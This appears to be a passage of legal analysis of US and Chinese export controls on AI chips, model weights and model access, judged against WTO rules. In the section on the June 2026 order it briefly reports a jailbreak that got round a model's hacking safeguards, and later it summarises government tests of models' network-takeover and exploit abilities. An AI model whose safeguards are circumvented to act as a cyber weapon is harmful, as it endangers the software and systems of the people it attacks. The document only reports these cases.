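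## Chip controls on countries that are not adversaries

The United States also restricts chip exports to countries that are not adversaries, because it fears that the chips, or the computing power they provide, will reach Chinese companies. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences to ship advanced AI chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The United States cannot claim an emergency in its relations with these countries, so it would have to defend the rule by citing its relations with China.

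### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried a worldwide scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which sorted countries into three groups. According to Völkerrechtsblog, companies in the United States and eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could obtain chips without a licence. BIS would by default refuse exports to 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. All other countries fell into a middle group, including Poland and Portugal, although both are US allies in NATO.

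Each country in the middle group could import about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in computing power, between 2025 and 2027. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls with American security standards. Exporters could ship smaller orders under an exception with a yearly limit for each buyer, but they still had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more (about 202 H100s), according to JD Supra. The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models.

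Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies and allied governments protested, and two days before the deadline BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. But BIS left the text in its regulations for another eighteen months.

That caused confusion about the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which dates from November 2023. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some distributors wondered whether the requirement had lapsed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere obtained advanced chips during this period. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in guidance that the requirement had applied all along. Officials spent the following week arguing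 about whether their policy had opened a gap. This disagreement could help a country that claims under GATT Article X:3 that the United States does not administer its export rules uniformly.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced the worldwide scheme with narrower controls. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to the five named countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning buyers may pass the chips on to users who could not get a licence. The commerce secretary can add other countries to the list.

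Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States do not need a licence in the five countries if the exporter reports the sale. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to apply for one.

The rule's other control applies everywhere, including in allied countries. It covers chips for data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see, because it considers them less of a threat.

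The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, so the threshold is about 758 of either chip, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same computing power. The threshold is a little over a third of that cluster's computing power. Most ordinary cloud customers fall below it, but companies that run a popular chatbot can exceed it without training any models.

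Morrison Foerster points out that operators must add up the computing power of linked data centres and that the control also applies to chips they already own. An operator that wants to start renting this much power to Chinese companies needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

BIS said in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS now licenses the chips according to who will rent them, but it still does not license the rental itself.

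### Do these controls restrict exports?

The Diffusion Rule's caps were quotas, which Article XI:1 plainly forbids. They would have violated the article even on Jaffe's narrow reading, under which it covers only licences that share out quotas. They would also have violated Article XIII, which Czechoslovakia invoked in 1949, because the United States did not limit exports to its eighteen favoured allies in the same way.

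The licence requirement for the five countries probably also breaches Article XI:1. Queiroz (2026) writes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the requirement is not an embargo but lets Washington approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria, and earlier panels found that such discretion is itself a restriction. The exemption for American buyers does not remove the restriction, since everyone else still needs permission.

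Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia raise the same uncertainty as the rest of the foreign direct product rule. The data-centre control also applies when no chip crosses a border, such as when a Malaysian operator replaces a local customer with a Chinese one. Article XI:1 covers importing, exporting and selling for export, so it probably does not apply to what an owner does with a chip already in a Malaysian data centre.

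Malaysia could still challenge the control as it applies to new shipments from the United States. Its objection to the limits on renting out computing power would fall mainly under the WTO's agreement on services.

### Do they discriminate?

A Chilean company can buy H100s for a data centre in Chile without a licence, while a Brazilian company needs one for the same chips in Brazil. Article I:1 forbids this kind of difference. Brazil would not have to show that its smuggling record is as good as Chile's, because identical chips are the same product whatever the risk of diversion. The United States would have to make its argument about that risk under the security exception.

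Jaffe doubts China's Article I claim because governments have long coordinated export controls. That reasoning is weaker here because the United States named the five countries on its own and wants most of them as partners in enforcement.

The exemption for American companies is harder to attack, although it looks more unfair. Chips for Google's data centre in Malaysia and chips for its Malaysian competitor go to the same country, so Article I:1 does not obviously apply. A complaining country would have to show that the exemption favours some destinations in practice. It could rely on the 2000 ruling against Canada, which had exempted certain carmakers from import duty. That exemption applied to cars from any country, but the carmakers bought mostly from their own affiliates, so a few countries got most of the benefit. Thailand, for example, could argue that the US exemption favours Malaysia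 if American companies own a much larger share of Malaysia's data centres, but it would need good ownership figures. A foreign cloud company's main complaint is that it has to wait for chips while Amazon or Microsoft does not, which is also an issue of trade in services.

The Diffusion Rule also conflicted with the word "unconditionally" in Article I:1, because the United States offered a larger cap only to governments that adopted its security standards.

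Nearly all the countries in the middle group belong to the WTO, and any of those members could have brought the claims under Articles I, XI and XIII. Völkerrechtsblog is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that a country in this group had "no international legal forum to contest its classification". The United States could not have stopped a panel from hearing the claims, though it could have appealed to the paralysed Appellate Body.

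### Must the emergency involve the country restricted?

The emergency clause does not specify whose relations must be in crisis, and the Hong Kong panel accepted that an emergency can arise between other countries. A government that feared being drawn into a war might restrict sales to a neutral neighbour of its likely enemy, to keep goods from reaching that enemy. Good relations between the United States and Malaysia would therefore not be enough on their own to defeat an American defence under the clause.

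The defence would fail for a different reason. The United States restricts sales to Malaysia mainly because of China, and US relations with China are not at or near breakdown by the standard of the 2022 rulings. Restricting sales to a friendly country as well does not create the emergency that the defence requires. A panel may even compare the controls to the steel tariffs, which applied to allies because of a Chinese surplus.

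The United States has a stronger argument about Russia, which is also under a US arms embargo. The Hong Kong panel cited the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine as an example of the gravity that the Hong Kong dispute lacked. The United States could plausibly defend refusing a licence for a data centre in Thailand that planned to serve Russian companies. But the new rule treats customers from all the embargoed countries alike, and most of the demand comes from China. An emergency involving Russia would justify only a small part of what BIS restricts, unless the United States could show that Chinese companies' computing power was linked to the war.

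### Can diversion count as indirect supply?

The word "indirectly" in the military supply clause fits smuggling well. If a front company in Singapore orders processors for a Chinese military laboratory, the purpose of the sale is to supply the laboratory, no matter how many companies handle the goods along the way.

But proving diversion would only show that chips get from Malaysia to China. The United States would also need to show that the chips were going to an army, and most smuggled AI chips presumably go to the kinds of commercial companies that would buy them openly if they could. If smugglers took one in five chips sold in a country to China, and one in ten of those went to the military, only 2% of the chips sold in that country would supply an army. A control on Malaysia therefore can't have a stronger justification under this clause than the control on China that it supports.

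If a panel accepted the restrictions on China, however, it would have good grounds to accept reasonable steps against evasion, because a control that anyone could avoid by ordering through Singapore would achieve little. Ikeda's approach also makes a licence requirement easier to justify than a ban. BIS could ask an unknown Malaysian company about its owners and customers, and refuse a licence if the answers suggested a military buyer. Refusing because the company has Chinese commercial customers would be much harder to defend.

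The evidence of diversion varies by country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Malaysia is investigating alleged re-exports, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). These are still allegations, but they give the United States something specific to show a panel about South-East Asia.

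The United States seems to have less evidence to justify listing Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises BIS for never explaining why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans to use a large data centre. If that is the reason, the listing is a poor tool, because other controls already cover the project. TikTok's founding company, ByteDance, has its headquarters in China, so its subsidiaries already needed licences, and the worldwide data-centre control applies if a Brazilian operator owns the chips and rents them to ByteDance. Requiring a licence from every other non-American buyer in Brazil adds nothing to those controls. A panel would let the United States decide whether the listing was necessary, but would want it to show how the listing relates to military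 supply.

The data-centre control has a different weakness. BIS justifies it by saying that advanced models are powerful enough to support "military- and intelligence-related activities" such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. That justification is about what the computing power could do, but the test in the clause is the purpose of the trade. Once the total passes 12,000,000 TPP, the control applies to a Chinese drug company as much as to an arms maker. The exemption for recommender systems helps the United States a little, because it shows that BIS tried to leave out one harmless use, but a complainant could ask why BIS did not leave out others.

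### A worldwide cap or a list of risky countries?

The new rule is easier to defend than the Diffusion Rule, mainly because BIS can consider who the buyer is. The Diffusion Rule capped the number of chips that countries such as Poland could buy, so BIS could have refused a Polish hospital's order because Polish banks and universities had ordered first, even if no one suspected the hospital of supplying an army.

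The best defence of a cap is that officials cannot track every chip. A country with 50,000 H100s has fewer to lose to smugglers than one with 500,000, and its government may agree to police buyers in exchange for a higher cap. This plausibly links the cap to security. But the cap would first have to fit one of the security exception's clauses, and a cap that treats hospitals and front companies alike has little to do with supplying an army and looks more like a decision about how much AI computing each country should have.

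A shorter list requires BIS to justify each country on it, whereas under the Diffusion Rule it could say that every country outside a small circle of allies was in the same position. The exemption for American companies also weakens the claim that the rule is only about diversion. Washington can truthfully say that it supervises its own companies more easily, and the reporting requirement supports this. But a British bank with an excellent record needs a licence in Singapore and not in London, while an American start-up with no record needs none in either city. A panel would probably not call that bad faith, but it might conclude that BIS was also protecting American cloud companies.

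### How the affected governments have responded

Singapore's ministries for digital development and trade said they were studying the rule "carefully" and consulting companies and US authorities. They also want to find ways to give Singaporean businesses trusted access to the technology, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

Malaysia has the most at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November that they should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify how the rule applies to data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports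 that his ministry planned to notify 117 approved projects once it had the official requirements. By 1 December he had complained to parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the controls without knowing who was importing the chips, and had asked the United States for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He rejected any similar limit on Chinese or other foreign investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The BIS rule, by contrast, controls chips going into Malaysian data centres. Anwar described such conditions as a matter for private companies, and a company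 may choose its own customers. But if his government enforced the condition, or pressed companies to follow it, Malaysia would itself be restricting exports to China and every other WTO member except the United States. Even informal pressure could create a legal problem, because Japan's informal requests to its chipmakers were held to fall under Article XI:1 in 1988.

Brazil's government was assessing the impact of the US chip restriction in mid-November, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz writes that the rule could affect the government's purchase of a supercomputer, as well as the private data centres it encourages through a programme called Redata. Galão (2026), in *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil*, describes how the dispute adds to American pressure on Brazil's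 farm exports.

The Singaporean and Malaysian statements mention talks with Washington but no WTO complaint. Governments can also question a measure in WTO committees, which attracts much less attention than a lawsuit, so one of them may have raised the rule there. Brazil seems the most likely to sue, since it requested WTO consultations over US tariffs in August 2025.

All five governments have reason to hesitate before suing. They need licences from BIS, the agency whose rules they would be challenging, and it has warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion with tighter chip controls or restrictions on their exports to the United States. The United States would have to defend such import restrictions separately under the security exception, and its defence would be weak, because blocking imports of goods like Malaysian furniture does not keep chips from a foreign army. But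 a government that depends on American customers may not want to risk losing sales. Malaysia is also counting on investment from the companies the rule exempts, including a $15 billion project by Google.

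## Export controls on AI models

Besides controlling AI chips, the United States has twice tried to control AI models. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of the most advanced models on its control list, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed an 18-day ban on foreigners using two models. Such controls are probably easier to defend at the WTO than the chip controls. Most people use a powerful model as an online service, and the WTO's services agreement does little to stop a country from withholding its own companies' services from foreigners.

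### The control on weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without its developer. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose weights are unpublished). The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take almost five months to perform that many operations.

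*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that published weights were exempt. BIS never enforced the entry.

### Eighteen days in June

The second attempt concerned the American company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It had not widely released its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. On 9 June 2026 it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or giving any foreign person access to them. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

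Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS's regulations also let it privately tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS has often sent such "is-informed" letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

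Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

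Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models (quoted in Willison, 2026).

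Commerce's authority to do this remains doubtful. BIS had long advised companies that using software over a network is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. But a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations still do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law was insufficient. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the June order.

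American courts will have to decide whether the law allowed Lutnick to send his letter. A WTO panel would treat the letter as a government measure either way.

### A disk, a file and an interface

A foreign customer could get the use of an American model in three ways, and different WTO rules may apply to each.

The developer could ship the weights on a drive. One of the largest published models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. A drive is a good, so GATT applies, and requiring a discretionary licence to export it would breach Article XI:1, just as it does for chips. The United States could object that it was controlling the information and not the drive, but that argument would probably fail. In a 1997 dispute over Canada's treatment of foreign magazines,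 the Appellate Body accepted that articles and advertisements have some attributes of services but still treated the printed magazine as a good.

At the other extreme, the customer could send prompts to a model running in the United States and receive the answers. Nearly all users of closed models do this, either through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the prompts. Providing this access is a service. In a 2005 case about online gambling, the Appellate Body applied GATS to websites in Antigua that served customers in the United States, and a model in Virginia that serves users in Toronto is in the same position.

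The difficult case is the third, in which the developer sends the weights over the internet to a data centre in Tokyo. The operator there receives exactly what it would have received on the disk, which is a good reason to apply GATT. But no object has crossed a border, and a company that supplies something electronically usually supplies a service.

The closest ruling supports applying GATS to AI models. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's GATS commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sent over the internet, as the United States had argued in bringing the case. But the ruling interpreted a single Chinese commitment, so it does not decide how to classify every file. Goods can also be intangible, since the international customs classification has a heading for electricity. Indonesia gave software and other downloads their own tariff heading in 2018, with a duty of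 zero, but has since promised the United States that it will remove the heading.

A complaining government would probably bring claims under both GATT and GATS. It would much prefer to win under GATT, because GATS has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in GATT Article XI:1.

### Twenty-eight years without an answer

Since 1998, when WTO members divided the study of electronic commerce among their councils on goods, services and intellectual property, they have avoided deciding which rules apply to it. The question is still open, according to Jose's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). The European Union has long held that electronic transmissions can be services. Other members, including Japan and Canada, have argued that sorting transmissions into goods, services and intellectual property is unlikely to work well for digital trade.

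Most of the argument has been about customs duties. In 1998 WTO members also agreed not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing this moratorium, usually for about two years at a time. India, South Africa and Indonesia came to argue that it covered only the transmission, the "bits and bytes", and left governments free to tax the film or program being sent. The United States and its supporters wanted it to cover the content as well, since that is what people pay for.

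The moratorium lapsed at the end of March 2026. At a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two years. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed those two countries for the impasse. Sixty-seven members now plan to apply an e-commerce agreement that bans such duties among themselves, and 23 members made a similar promise that took effect on 8 May. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the council took no decision on the moratorium in October.

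The moratorium does not make controls on models more or less lawful, because it concerned duties rather than licences and governments could not enforce it through WTO disputes. It matters here mainly because it gave members a reason to define digital transmissions, which they still have not done.

### Whose services does GATS protect?

An order that stops Anthropic from serving Canadians clearly affects trade in services. GATS defines that trade to include supplying a service from one member's territory into another's, without distinguishing between imports and exports. Its rules on most-favoured-nation treatment (Article II), market access (Article XVI) and national treatment (Article XVII) are narrower, because each protects the services and service suppliers "of any other Member". National treatment means that a government must treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own.

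Anthropic is an American supplier, the service it sells from the United States is an American service, and the user in Toronto is a consumer. Canada therefore cannot complain under any of the three articles merely because its citizens have lost access, however abruptly. The negotiators of GATS wanted to open markets to foreign sellers, and they included very little to protect foreign buyers when a supplier's own government orders it to stop selling.

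That probably settles the question for most of those the June order affected, such as a Canadian hospital or a German ministry, but not for foreign companies that use the models to provide their own services to American customers.

Anthropic has partnerships with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian company that plans to give Claude to 50,000 employees, and with DXC, an American competitor. Both sell computer services to businesses in the United States. Under the June order, an engineer at TCS in Mumbai could not have used Fable to repair an American bank's software, while an American engineer at DXC could have. The United States has made broad market access and national treatment commitments for computer services. India could argue that the order breached Article XVII by giving DXC an advantage over TCS in the American market.

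The United States could reply that DXC also employs many engineers outside the United States, whom the order would have barred too, and that neither company could use the models for most of June because Anthropic had turned them off for everyone. The second reply is weaker for the last few days of the control. From 26 June, the trusted partners on Lutnick's list and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5, while foreign competitors not on the list still had no access. An Article XVII claim would be strongest against an arrangement like that, especially if it lasted for years.

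Article II would add little to a challenge to the June order, which treated all foreigners alike. It would matter more if a future control exempted companies from close allies, as the Diffusion Rule did for chips. India could then claim that its companies were treated worse than British ones, and Article II applies even in sectors that the United States has not promised to open. Exempting allies would therefore expose a model control to a discrimination claim, though it would also make the control easier to justify on security grounds.

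### Foreign companies and employees in the United States

GATS also protects foreign companies that set up in another member's territory. The American export rules define a foreign person partly by where an organisation is incorporated. A Japanese bank's American subsidiary would normally count as American, so the June order did not bar it from using Fable. The order might have barred the bank's New York branch, which is not a separate company. GATS treats both the subsidiary and the branch as a commercial presence, and if the United States has opened the sector to Japanese banks, it must give them the same conditions of competition as American banks.

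Even the subsidiary could have been at a disadvantage, because a foreign-owned company is more likely to bring in managers and engineers from its head office on temporary visas, and those people could not have used the models. National treatment covers rules that are the same for everyone on paper but put foreign suppliers at a disadvantage in practice. Japan would need evidence that Japanese-owned companies employ more such people than their American competitors.

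GATS gives much less protection to foreigners who work for American companies. It covers people who enter a country to supply a service, but an annex excludes measures on access to the job market and on permanent employment. A French researcher at Anthropic helps an American company supply an American service, so France would have almost no grounds for a complaint.

In that case, the harm falls mainly on the United States. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that even a control limited to weights would apply to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the weakness that worried the government. He argues that in the longer run it would make it hard for American AI companies to hire from abroad.

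### Private letters and fair administration

Article VI of GATS requires governments to administer measures of general application in a "reasonable, objective and impartial manner". It also entitles an affected service supplier to a prompt review of administrative decisions. The first duty applies only in sectors that a government has promised to open, which for the United States include computer services.

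The June order would be hard to defend by this standard. Commerce sent it privately, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other government departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Four members of Congress from both parties had already written to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had of military intelligence use, whether he had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and what would make him lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

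There is also reason to suspect that the order was biased against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. But Anthropic is American, so a foreign government could not bring a case on its behalf. The foreign government would have to show that the order was unfair to its own country's service suppliers.

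The United States could also argue that a letter to one company is not a measure of general application. In a 1997 case about import limits on underwear, the Appellate Body held that a measure can be general even if it names a single country, as long as it affects an unidentified number of businesses. It has also treated a licence for a particular company as too specific to qualify. Lutnick's letter falls between the two, because it had one addressee but determined what an unlimited number of foreign companies could buy. The better view is that the letter was general, because otherwise a government could avoid the duty by writing privately to whichever company dominates a market.

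If a complainant won on this point, the models would still be controlled, but the United States would have to run its controls more openly, for example by publishing the level of ability at which a model needs a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do this through an existing temporary category on its control list.

Governments can also raise such problems at the WTO without filing a dispute. The WTO's *Services bodies discuss digital payments, LDC participation and trade trends* (2026) records that US semiconductor measures were among the concerns raised in the Council for Trade in Services in the week of 30 November.

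### Why TRIPS adds little

A developer's weights are valuable partly because they are secret, and TRIPS requires members to protect trade secrets from people who take or use them dishonestly. It does not give the owner a right to sell them abroad if the owner's government objects. Intellectual property rights generally let an owner stop others from using something, but a government may still restrict what the owner does with it, as governments do with patented medicines that have not passed safety tests.

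TRIPS also mainly concerns how a member treats other members' nationals, so it has little bearing on an American order to an American company about its own model. A claim would be more plausible if the United States stopped a French developer from retrieving weights it had stored in an American data centre, but the order would still restrict moving the file, not the developer's rights in it.

### Cutting off allies to keep out an army

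If a complaint got past these obstacles, the United States would turn to Article XIV *bis*, the security exception in the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)*. The exception applies to the whole agreement (Hrynkiv and Delimatsis, 2020, *Security exceptions under the GATS*). Its military clause covers action relating to services "carried out directly or indirectly for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment".

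Lutnick's stated fear fits these words quite well. If a Chinese military intelligence unit subscribed to Fable through a front company and used it to search for flaws in foreign software, Anthropic would unknowingly be provisioning a military establishment, and the United States could refuse that customer.

The difficulty is how many other customers the model had. Anthropic had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people, so even if a thousand of them had worked for hostile military intelligence services, they would have been no more than one user in 200,000. That ratio is even more lopsided than in Ikeda's turtle example, where he already thought a ban looked suspicious.

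The United States' best answer is that a single hostile user could do great damage with the model, which would make it the kind of sensitive item for which Ikeda relaxes his test. Anthropic had reported that an earlier version of Mythos found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An army needs large numbers of processors for them to make much difference, but one subscription to such a model might be enough to do serious harm. However, the two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak could do, and Commerce would have to show a panel more evidence than Anthropic had seen.

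The United States could also argue that it had no way to sort the users, since a front company can claim to be Canadian and Anthropic admitted that it could not check nationality quickly. That would explain a short halt, but not why the order covered users whose identity was not in doubt, such as a British government agency or Anthropic's own staff. The clause on provisioning a military establishment does not specify whose military it means, so refusing the British armed forces would literally fall under it. But the United States would still have to explain how that refusal protected its own security.

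A panel would probably accept an order that lasted 18 days while officials and the company worked out a safer arrangement. It should not accept the same order as a permanent rule, because once a company can check its customers, a ban on every foreigner has too little to do with supplying an army.

The United States might have had an easier defence for June 2026, because it had recently been at war with Iran. An editorial published in Dawn on 16 June described an "acrimonious temporary ceasefire". GATS has the same emergency clause as GATT, which covers action taken in time of war, and the regulation behind Lutnick's letter applies to Iranian military intelligence as well as Chinese and Russian. Under the test from the Russian transit case, the United States would then need only a plausible link between the war and the order, such as keeping a hacking tool from an enemy. But officials spoke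 mainly of China and Russia, so a panel might wonder whether they had considered Iran at all. The defence also would not last long after the war.

Article XIV *bis* also requires governments to inform the Council for Trade in Services as fully as possible of measures they take under the military and emergency clauses, and of when those measures end. A control that exists only in private letters is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

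### Weights that anyone can download

A government can make a company shut off an API within hours, but it cannot recall model weights that people in dozens of countries have already copied. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) states that developers lose control once they publish the weights. American export rules generally exempt published software, and China's draft controls on AI technology also exempt what is already public.

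A government could forbid developers to publish a model's weights. But that would keep the weights from its own citizens too, so it would restrict publishing more than exporting, and in the United States it would raise constitutional free-speech problems. It also wouldn't stop foreign developers from publishing their own models.

In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3's hacking abilities with those of the best closed models, which they ran without their usual safeguards. On a simulated company network where a full takeover took 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. In a separate test with 41 recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the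 best closed models did so on about 20 of them.

Judging by those results, the United States still had something worth keeping from a foreign army. If free models close the gap with American ones, both the policy and its legal defence will weaken, because an order that stops a Canadian company from using Fable has little to do with provisioning an army that can download an equally good model for free.

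A government can still restrict the hardware that models run on. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 H200s. Needing that many chips is an obstacle for a small hacking group but hardly for an army, and the number is far below the threshold in BIS's November 2026 data-centre rule.

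## China's controls on minerals and AI technology

China accuses the United States of misusing security controls, but since 2023 it has built up its own. It licenses exports of minerals that chipmakers and arms makers need, and in October 2026 it proposed to control 23 AI technologies. If another government challenged these measures, China would need the same exception the United States would use to defend its chip controls. China's bans on supplying foreign armed forces would be easier to defend than most of the American controls, but the measures it openly imposed as retaliation would be harder to defend.

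### From gallium to rare earths

China's controls began with gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, radar and infrared equipment. From 1 August 2023, exporters needed a licence to ship either metal to any country. At the time, China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium. Its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced the requirement within days of the Dutch government publishing its rule on chipmaking equipment. In September 2024, China added antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants, to its controls.

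On 3 December 2024, a day after a new package of American chip controls took effect, MOFCOM issued a notice aimed only at the United States. Its first clause banned exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. The second generally banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, and required stricter checks on graphite.

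In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths to any country. They include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026).

That October, China announced controls on five more rare earths, some processing technology and equipment, and some battery and graphite materials. It also planned to require licences for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. A German company would have needed Beijing's permission to sell a €20,000 batch of magnets to South Korea if the batch contained €20 of controlled Chinese material. This requirement was due to take effect on 1 December 2025 but did not, because China suspended the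 October rules under its November deal with Washington.

### What is in force in December 2026

China extended its suspensions of export controls in November 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the rare earth extension as preserving part of the earlier deal. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the second clause of the 2024 notice is also suspended, but the ban on supplying the American military remains in force.

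| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military (2024) | In force |
| General ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Further rare earth and battery controls, including the reach over foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
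| Controls on 23 AI technologies | Proposed, with an interim duty to register exports |

The suspensions do not free the trade. An American company that wants Chinese gallium still depends on an export licence under the 2023 rule.

### The AI technology proposal

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it in *Announcement No. 48* (2026). Twenty-three concern AI and fall into four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

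China would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The bans would cover AI that writes and alters malicious code. They would also cover the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need licences to export AI tools that help find software flaws, as well as some AI chip designs. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports that they would also need a licence to export models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

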